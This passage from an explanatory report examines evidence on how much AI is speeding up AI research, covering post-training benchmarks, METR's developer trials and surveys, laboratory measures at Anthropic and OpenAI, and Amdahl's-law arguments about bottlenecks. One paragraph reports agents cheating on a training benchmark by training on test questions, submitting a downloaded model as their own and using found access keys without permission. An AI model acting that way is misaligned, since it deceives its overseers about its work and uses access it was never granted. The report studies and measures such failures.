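| Test | Base model, chat format (%) | Base model, shown examples in plain format (%) | Trained by Opus 4.6 (%) | Developers' own version (%) |
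|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

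The agent tripled the base models' average score, but much of that gain is possible without any training. Base models struggle with the chat format of the tests, and showing them a few examples in a plain format raises their average to 18.1 per cent. On four of the seven tests, this works at least as well as the agent's training. Most of the agent's advantage over this method comes from calling software functions, which means turning a request into a correctly written command.

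AI agents sometimes train a model to score higher on a particular test than the developer's own version does. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent on one test, while Google's version scored 67 per cent. The agent had the easier task, because it trained the model only for that test and Google was building a general assistant. However, developers can use more computing power, and they spend thousands of chip-hours on post-training.

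In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 worked without help to train a model to write short programs. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove anything that resembled the test questions and started training on about 200,000 examples. The training run timed out after almost six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, fixed an error caused by a missing file and used the remaining time for a slightly larger run. The model's score rose from 0 to 37 per cent, and the agent's own use of Opus 4.5 cost less than five dollars.

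Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Rank and colleagues used a language model to detect cheating and gave the base model's score to any run it caught.

Scores rose from 9.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 17.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. Other researchers have since improved the results by giving agents a more orderly way to work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes one system that organises the search for data as a tree of alternatives, and another that guides the agent through fixed steps for planning, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo itself generates many post-training tasks, so that developers can train a model to do this work well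 without such guidance.

### Contributions to real research

AI has also sped up the training of leading models. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a better way to break up a large matrix multiplication that Google uses to train its Gemini models. This made the calculation 23 per cent faster on average. Because the calculation is a small part of training, Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent, which is still a useful saving on a run that costs many millions of dollars.

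A second example comes from AI safety. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave AI agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model must learn from the imperfect answers of a weaker one. Researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Chan and colleagues cite this work as a case in which agents autonomously produced better solutions than human experts. The problem suits agents because a computer can measure how much of the gap between the weak and strong models a method closes.

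Lu and colleagues tried to automate the whole process of producing a paper. Their system, which they described in *Nature* in March 2026, came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote up the results. The team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, and one passed peer review. This shows that AI can complete every step of a small project, but it is weaker evidence about the quality of the research, since only one of the three papers passed and workshops have lower standards than the main conference.

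### Work inside the laboratories

The leading AI companies now report how well their agents do everyday research. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

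More detailed figures from OpenAI in November show that this ability is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. So an agent that can do some tasks lasting several days may still fail at many that take a few hours.

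Debugging also remains difficult for AI systems. Chan and colleagues cite the system card, or safety report, that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra. The system card describes research debugging tasks that the model fails. Experienced researchers can solve them, but need hours or days.

These results look poor beside METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on benchmarks and in companies' own work. The horizons based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are uncertain because Naam had no METR measurements for these models and estimated their horizons from an index of other test scores. Employees also choose which tasks to give an agent, so the companies'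 tasks are not a fixed test like METR's. But OpenAI reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, so at least part of the gap is real.

### Why clear scores help AI

When a computer can check a model's answers, developers can train the model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to its successful attempts. Epoch AI found signs that AI progress had accelerated, mainly in programming and mathematics, where this training works well. It warns that abilities that are harder to check may not have improved as quickly.

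Clear scores also help AI systems after training. In the speedrun, an agent could try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that made the program faster, without having to predict which would work. A researcher choosing between two directions for the next year has no such score and may not know for months whether the choice was right.

But an AI system can score well without achieving what the score is meant to measure. METR's *Notes* describe a test in which software maintainers reviewed code that AI agents had written to fix real programs. All the code had passed the automatic checks, but the maintainers would have rejected about half of it. The brittle changes in the speedrun and the cheating in PostTrainBench are more extreme examples of the same problem. People caught many of these failures only by checking more than the score.

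Tests with clear scores are good evidence of how well AI systems can do a large part of AI research, such as making a program run faster or repairing a failed training run. This is real research work that laboratories pay people well to do. The tests are much weaker evidence of how well AI systems can choose problems or decide whether a surprising result matters.

In its November update, METR tested some of this judgement directly. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a task its own researchers do, and had staff score the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, but that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

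A few such tasks are not enough to establish a trend. METR can add harder programming problems and have a computer mark the solutions, but experts have to read each evaluation design and may disagree about how good it is. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to measure.

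## How much faster people work with AI

People still direct most AI research, so tests of agents working alone don't show how much a laboratory gains from them. The worker speedup, or how much faster people work with AI, is meant to measure that gain. Measuring it exactly would require the same person to do the same work twice, once with AI and once without. Researchers approximate this by randomly choosing which tasks people may use AI for, asking people to imagine working without it, or comparing their output before and after they start using it. Estimates for programmers range from a slowdown in early 2025 to seventeen times as many lines of code in 2026, partly because the tools improved and partly because the methods measure different things.

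### METR's trial of early 2025

METR ran the best-known experiment between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 programmers completed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects. They had worked on these projects for five years on average.

Each programmer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. They reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. Because they defined the tasks before the coin toss, AI could not improve the result just by producing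 longer code or splitting a task into several smaller ones.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. They thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as without AI, but they were actually working 0.84 times as fast. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would cut the time by almost 40 per cent.

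Screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing instructions, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. The projects were large and had many unwritten conventions, which the programmers knew well but the AI often missed. Excessive optimism about AI probably slowed the programmers too. They could choose whether to use it on the tasks where it was allowed, so those who could tell when it was unhelpful should have lost little time.

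Experiments with an older kind of tool had found a benefit. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at three companies, which gave a random selection of their 4,867 developers an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Developers with the assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The trials took place during ordinary work and counted finished tasks instead of timing a fixed list.

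The slowdown METR measured is out of date, because the models involved are several generations old. The gap between what the programmers believed and what METR measured still matters for judging how much to trust self-reports. METR knows of no other study that has compared self-reported and measured speed for the same people.

### Why the follow-up broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They completed more than 800 tasks, but METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable. In the raw estimates, the returning programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new recruits took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. These are speedups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times, and either could be due to chance.

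Most of the known problems make the speedup look smaller than it was. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and they probably gained the most from using it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part held back tasks they were unwilling to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made people less willing to work without AI.

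Other programmers submitted tasks but did not finish them when the coin toss ruled out AI. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the average time without AI was too short, which again understated the benefit of AI.

Running several agents at once could bias the estimates in either direction. A programmer might start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting. Counting the whole wait makes AI look slower than it is, while leaving out the time spent switching back and checking makes it look faster. Some programmers also took on more tasks that suited AI once they had agents, so the hours saved on those tasks may overstate how much more useful work they did.

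METR thinks the true speedup was probably higher than its raw estimates, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much higher. The trial was most likely to miss the heaviest users of AI, who may be the best guide to what happens inside an AI company.

METR has considered several new designs for its experiments. Shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop people from withholding the ones AI does best, but it would be less realistic than letting them work on their own projects. METR could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more people might refuse to join. All these experiments become more expensive as AI improves, because someone still has to do the work without AI, which is slower.

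### Speed and value

Surveys are cheaper and don't require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. On speed, the median respondent estimated that their tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. Three questions about value, meaning how much more useful work they produced with AI, had median answers between 1.4 and 2 times.

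METR tried several wordings because people find it hard to estimate value. In one, respondents estimated how long it would have taken them to produce equally valuable work without AI. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, a team would need to replace them.

AI can increase people's speed more than the value of their work, because it changes which tasks they do. Suppose a researcher spends nine tenths of the week on work that AI doesn't speed up and the other tenth on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same tasks would have taken 3.9 weeks (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), so the researcher can truthfully report a 3.9-fold speedup. But if the website is just a convenience that nobody would have built by hand, the week's work is worth little more than it would have been without AI. Value is therefore the better guide to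 how much AI adds to research.

Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about AI. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made their estimates more accurate, or it may have led them to overcorrect.

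The respondents thought the gains were growing. Looking back, they estimated a median increase in value of 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The 1.3 figure is close to the speedup that programmers in METR's trial believed they were getting at that time, when AI was in fact slowing them down.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic has surveyed its own employees several times. The Decoder reports that in March 2026, 130 of them gave a median estimate that the company's Mythos Preview model had increased their output fourfold. Anthropic thinks the real figure is somewhat lower.

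METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys consider how long their current tasks would take without AI, and so report a gain in speed rather than value. In METR's own survey, the median answers about value were roughly half to two thirds of the median answer about speed. The same ratios would reduce Anthropic's fourfold increase to about 1.9 to 2.7 times. This conversion is rough because Anthropic's staff have different jobs and tools, but the range includes Kwa's best guess of 2.5, which he based on how much code they produce. Redwood Research is more sceptical, and writes in its essay on the survey that reasonably informed Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in detail put the increase closer to 1.5 times than to 4.

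A poorly designed survey can also make AI look less capable than it is. In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier survey, which asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic relied mainly on their answers when it concluded that the model could not automate research. The survey did not measure how much faster employees worked with the model.

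The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who thought replacement almost impossible had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45 per cent. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* adds that a table in the survey referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers. Five employees at first chose a higher probability. Anthropic followed up with them, but not with those whose answers implied less risk, and reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said that it didn't. METR agreed that the model could not automate research, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

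Linch (2026) writes in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that Anthropic's staff now report a much higher speedup, of 12 times. The essay doesn't identify the survey, the number of respondents or the question asked, so this figure is much weaker evidence than the March result. Cotra's estimate of about 10 times is similar, but she inferred it from overall progress. Outsiders have little evidence to check such figures against. When METR examined the company's records for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

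### A company that tried to double its output

Records of finished work don't rely on people imagining a month without AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are batches of code changes that a programmer proposes for colleagues to review and add to the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Their average rose from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

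AI may not have caused the whole increase. To isolate its effect, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, mostly in early 2026, and could have come from better models and automated code review, or from something unrelated to AI. AI therefore multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and 2.1, and the data cannot narrow that range.

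Starting to use AI increased a developer's output by only about 12 per cent. Most of the gain was associated with continued use. Output roughly tripled among the heaviest quarter of users and did not rise among the lightest, though productive people may simply use AI more. Adopting AI increased pull requests by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, which could be due to chance. That fits METR's finding that AI was little help to experts working on large, mature projects.

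When a company sets a target, people may find ways to reach it without getting more done, such as splitting their work into smaller pieces. The developers do not seem to have done this, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. They worked slightly more days, but this accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes increased faster than new features, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or ones that AI had introduced.

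The company produced about three times as many pull requests as before, but only one and a half times as many people were reviewing them. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and commented on 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent. AI reviewers took over much of the checking and by the end covered 84 per cent of pull requests. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That measure would not reveal faults that nobody has noticed yet, or code that will be hard to maintain.

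This company was close to a best case. It put no limit on what developers could spend on AI, and its monthly spending on Claude Code, one of the tools, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked output beyond lines of code, to software that people can download. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. Comparing developers from the same period would have been less reliable, because many who appeared not to use AI may have been using it privately.

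| What the developers produced | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Except for releases, the figures combine the effects of tools that complete code as someone types, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. The true effect on releases could therefore be larger than 30 per cent.

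Some of the difference between the top and bottom of the table comes from code that has little value. AI often uses more lines for the same job. Kwa estimated that tasks finished by 10 programmers in METR's first trial contained between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when the programmers could use AI. Other code does something new but unimportant, like the researcher's website.

Useful code can also get held up. A reviewer has to understand it and may reject it. In METR's study, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed automatic tests. Someone then has to combine accepted code with other changes, test the whole program and decide whether it is ready for users. If these steps take people as long as before, faster coding mostly lengthens the queue of code waiting for them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests labelled as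 AI-written took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to approval than comparable ones by the same developer.

Even when more software is released, people may not use more of it. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps since mid-2025 but no increase in how much people used new apps in the three months after release. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

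Demirer and colleagues measured the bottleneck by estimating the elasticity of substitution between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. An elasticity of zero means that neither can replace the other, and higher values mean that replacement is easier. Their estimate is low, at 0.25. In economists' standard formula, with equal weight on both inputs, doubling the AI's output while human effort stays fixed would increase the final result by 21 per cent, and unlimited AI output would increase it by only 26 per cent.

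Software releases are an imperfect guide to AI research, because a program that runs one experiment can be valuable even if nobody releases it, and a laboratory's internal tools don't need app-store customers. Code written in a laboratory could therefore be more likely to lead to a result than code on GitHub.

Figures from Anthropic give some support to this. If researchers needed a fixed amount of code for each unit of their other work, those who used to spend half their time coding could use at most twice as much code, but the amount at Anthropic increased eightfold. Kwa infers that the elasticity between coding and the rest of a researcher's work is probably at least 0.5, well above the GitHub estimate, although the two estimates describe different parts of the process.

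Kwa's inference depends on researchers writing more code only when that is the best use of their time. He accepts that some may write it because working with AI is fun. If most of the extra code adds little, the speedup could be less than twofold. Anthropic could check this by measuring how its researchers divide their time and what the new code does.

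## The research work that still needs people

Amdahl's law can be written as a formula, which shows how much the tasks that AI can't speed up limit the gain from those it can. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the work as a whole becomes

1/((1−*p*)+*p*/*s*)

times faster. Here *p* is a share of the time the work used to take. Consider a project that took 100 hours, 80 of which AI can make ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 hours and goes 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could never go more than 5 times faster. If AI can speed up 95 of the 100 hours tenfold, the project takes 14.5 hours, which is 6.9 times faster, and the limit rises to 20. In this case, extending AI to more of the work gains more than making it faster at what it already does.

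In the 28-hour version of the project, the work AI can't speed up takes 71 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent. OpenAI expects a similar shift in its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

Near the limit, small differences in *p* greatly change the productivity gain needed to speed up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed, which Redwood Research interprets as roughly fortyfold. Redwood's own guess is fivefold. Under the formula, a fortyfold requirement implies that faster staff speed up about 51 per cent of what progress depends on, while a fivefold requirement implies about 63 per cent. A difference of 12 percentage points in *p* therefore changes the required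 gain eightfold.

### When the mix of tasks changes

Researchers can speed up more than the formula predicts by shifting towards tasks that AI has made faster, because the formula assumes they keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. Suppose a researcher can improve a training method in two ways. The first is to think for 10 hours, then spend 10 hours coding and testing the single best idea. The second is to think for 2 hours, then spend 60 hours coding and testing a dozen rough ideas. Without AI, the first takes 20 hours and the second takes 62. If AI makes coding and testing ten times faster, the first takes 11 hours and the second takes 8. By switching to the second, the researcher finishes 2.5 times faster than before, although the formula gives a limit of 2 for someone who spends half their time coding and testing. This only works if there is enough compute for the extra tests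 and if researchers can learn from them what they would have learned by thinking.

A change in the mix of work can also make AI's contribution look larger than it is. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. According to Anthropic, the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but the company would probably never have spent four years of an engineer's time on them.

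For this reason, a commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code.

Making work easier can also create new work for people. Anthropic's staff now generate far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so someone has to choose among them.

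### What the laboratories count

The leading laboratories all use AI widely. Google told METR that its staff use AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas. Anthropic and OpenAI have published numbers, but these measure quite different things.

| Measure | Change | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI-written code | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Lines added to the company's main code that it can attribute to Claude |
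| Anthropic's AI-led research | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026 | Research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision |
| OpenAI's agent labour | From less than the human total before June 2026 to 3.1 times that total in mid-August | Eight-hour days of agent running time for each day of human work |

The figure for code comes from Anthropic's June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, and it probably understates Claude's share. Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote, and some of the lines not attributed to Claude came from automatic tools rather than people. The company's leaders put the share at 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

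However, the figure covers only the coding part of research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe it was going twice as fast. If AI did its part ten times faster, the formula implies that this part used to take at most 56 per cent of the time, even though AI was writing most of the code. The rest of the time would include waiting for experiments as well as human work.

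The second measure covers more than code. Favaro and P. Wright presented it in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how the company calculated the number. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 broader and narrower types. Claude studied how people and AI carried out each type of task. A separate Claude model then rated the work on a scale that Epoch AI designed, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

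To count towards the 26 per cent, AI has to do most of a task from a high-level request while people only supervise. More than 90 per cent of the work Anthropic measured involved at least collaboration between people and AI, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

The 26 per cent figure has several limitations. A Claude model rated the work of other Claude models and may share their blind spots. Written records probably miss decisions that people make in conversation, likely including some of the most important ones. The figure also measures the share of tasks, not the share of the research's value. Even so, the rise from 1 to 26 per cent in five months is too large to dismiss as a quirk of the method, unless the method changed.

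Agents can work more hours than the people around them and still depend on those people to finish the job. OpenAI's measure tracks effort rather than results, so an agent that spends a day on a dead end counts as much as one that solves the problem. OpenAI also reports that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. At Google DeepMind, about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

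### Whether research judgement will stay scarce

According to OpenAI, people there still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Researchers often call this judgement "taste". It includes recognising when a strange result is a discovery rather than a bug, and knowing when to give up on an approach. It matters most before a large training run, because a laboratory can afford only a few.

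Research taste may remain scarce partly because it is hard to train. A choice of research direction can't be scored quickly or clearly, and even when the results come in, nobody knows what the alternatives would have produced. In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer argues that developers can't build a practice environment for this skill because they can't have a model repeatedly rediscover the history of a science. Iyer concludes that AI helps research assistants more than it helps the senior researchers who choose the questions.

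Iyer supports this with a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, which compares research to picking apples. A robot can easily pick every apple up to a certain height, including some that people missed, but it can't reach the rest. A person and a robot may therefore pick the same number of apples but leave very different ones on the tree. In March 2026, agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work. Running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth, because the first run had already found the improvements within the agent's reach.

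The model explains why agents can make quick progress on a problem and then stall. It is weaker evidence that taste will remain the bottleneck, because it describes how far agents could get at one point in time, and better agents may get further. Iyer also cites the DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, who thinks taste depends on how much experience researchers have and how efficiently they learn from it. If he is right, AI might acquire taste once it has run enough experiments of its own. That could take a long time, since each experiment provides little evidence about whether the overall direction was sound.

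People are also needed to understand what AI has built. *My picture of the present in AI* describes AI-written code as generally sloppier and less reliable than code by human engineers, and says it is now more common for nobody, including the AI, to understand well how a piece of code fits into a larger system. This makes it harder to tell whether a surprising result is real. But the essay also says that experiments usually run in small, self-contained projects, where people and AI can follow what is going on and a failure is rarely a disaster.

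Anthropic argues that judgement matters less than people think. New ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, it says, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. AI is already good at this. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the gains depend on how inefficient the program was originally, so they don't carry over to real training runs.

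The weak-to-strong supervision project shows what this kind of persistence can achieve and what people still did. Two researchers spent about a week closing 23 per cent of the gap between a weak model's performance and a strong one's. Claude agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents came up with the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

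Anthropic also reports that in May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of employees' most open-ended coding tasks without needing correction, up 50 percentage points in six months, though a Claude model judged the results. In one case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours, which would normally take two or three days. The diagnosis was difficult, but an engineer had already identified the problem and could easily tell when it was fixed.

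To test judgement more directly, Anthropic reviewed records of its researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems between January and March 2026. It found 129 moments when the researcher took an unproductive detour. It then showed various models only the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent.

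These numbers make the models look better than they are, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher went wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If the rates of 64 and 20 per cent held generally, researchers would do better by always following the model only if they were going wrong more than two thirds of the time. The model could still be a useful second opinion, but the researcher would need judgement to know when to listen to it.

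The test covers small decisions within an investigation, such as what to check next. It is much weaker evidence about choosing which investigation to start or which training run to pay for. Anthropic accepts that it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce that kind of judgement. If they can't, it argues, people could specialise in setting directions while AI does the rest, so that each researcher steers far more work. By the formula, this could make research up to 20 times faster if setting directions used to take 5 per cent of researchers' time, but only up to 5 times faster if it took 20 per cent.

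Outsiders have been less impressed by Anthropic's evidence. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told Scientific American that he expected AI to keep progressing but did not see the "game changer" that the company suggested in its essay.

The two sides may be right about different parts of research. When experiments are small and cheap, a laboratory can often try many ideas instead of choosing carefully among them, and AI makes this easier. A laboratory can't do the same with its largest training runs. Judgement about what will still work at full scale is therefore likely to stay valuable longer than judgement about which small experiment to try, unless small experiments become a much better guide to large runs.

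### What the CSET workshop could not settle

Experts already disagreed about these questions in July 2025, when the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues report that those with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and AI far more capable than people. The other expected slower progress that would level off while AI was still worse than people in some important areas.

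Participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works. People who expect an explosion imagine the productivity gain growing from 20 per cent to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold, as faster research removes each remaining bottleneck. AI could also take over more and more of the work while progress levels off, because the results are too small to sustain further gains. Toner and colleagues call this a "fizzle". In their Amdahl's law scenario, AI never learns some essential tasks, such as devising whole research programmes, so people stay closely involved.

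People could lose their role in research even if it does not speed up. In a fizzle, they might do little of the work even as progress levels off. In the "expanding pie", research moves fast but keeps creating new work for people.

The experts also disagreed about whether AI that can automate AI research would be good at much else. Some thought it obvious that such a system would have broad abilities. Others expected it to need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error in the real world, before it could do well in fields such as medicine or manufacturing. If the second group is right, large effects in other fields would come some time after AI laboratories are automated.

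The workshop's participants doubted that new data would settle the main dispute in advance, because each group could explain away evidence against its view. If nobody has yet run into a serious bottleneck, there may not be one, or research may not have reached it. The jump in Anthropic's AI-led work from 1 to 26 per cent, a year after the workshop, is just as ambiguous: AI could be starting to take over the work rapidly, or it may have taken over only the easiest quarter.

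Tests of AI abilities have a similar weakness. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks in four levels, from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and coming up with ideas, to setting strategy at the top. When they wrote their report, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. They warn that there may be little sign of progress at the highest levels until shortly before full automation. The time AI takes to move from one level to the next may give some warning, though the highest levels could prove much harder than the lower ones.

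Some of the evidence they would like to see comes from inside companies. One example is how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. A laboratory that lets AI choose how to use expensive compute trusts the AI's judgement. Another is the share of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship. It would also help to know whether people keep having to take on new kinds of tasks as AI takes over their old ones, since the expanding pie depends on this.

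### Whether weakness at independent research matters

*AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that even if AI lacks judgement, it can speed up a laboratory substantially before it can do research alone. According to the essay, laboratories can gain more for now by shortening the time between a researcher's idea and its result. AI can turn instructions into code, work out what the researcher meant, run the experiments and warn the researcher when something looks wrong. These tasks don't require good taste, and developers can train models for all of them, because the results are easy to check or because developers can record how their own researchers do the work.

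AI could make research much faster without being able to do all of it. Suppose a project has ten equally long stages, and AI makes nine of them ten times faster but can't do the tenth at all. If people do the tenth stage at their usual speed, the whole project goes 5.3 times faster. The same AI would score zero on a test of independent research, because it could never finish a project alone.

There is some evidence of this at OpenAI, where several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team ended its sessions. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although the company's compute had also grown.

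METR estimated that models at Anthropic were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their previous pace, although AI did none of the measured work there fully autonomously. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. If the estimate is even roughly right, AI can speed up a laboratory substantially without doing research independently.

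But the essay's title overstates the case. An assistant that needs constant supervision takes up its user's time, which helps explain the slowdown in METR's early 2025 trial. Agents that need less help let one person direct more of them at once, so OpenAI's rate of human intervention is relevant to how fast its researchers can work.

AI's weakness at independent research also limits how much it can speed up its own development. In the ten-stage project, the speedup could never exceed 10 while a person had to do one stage. The work AI can't do alone may therefore be a poor guide to how much AI helps a laboratory today, but have a large effect on how much it could help in a few years.

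## Compute, data and training time as limits

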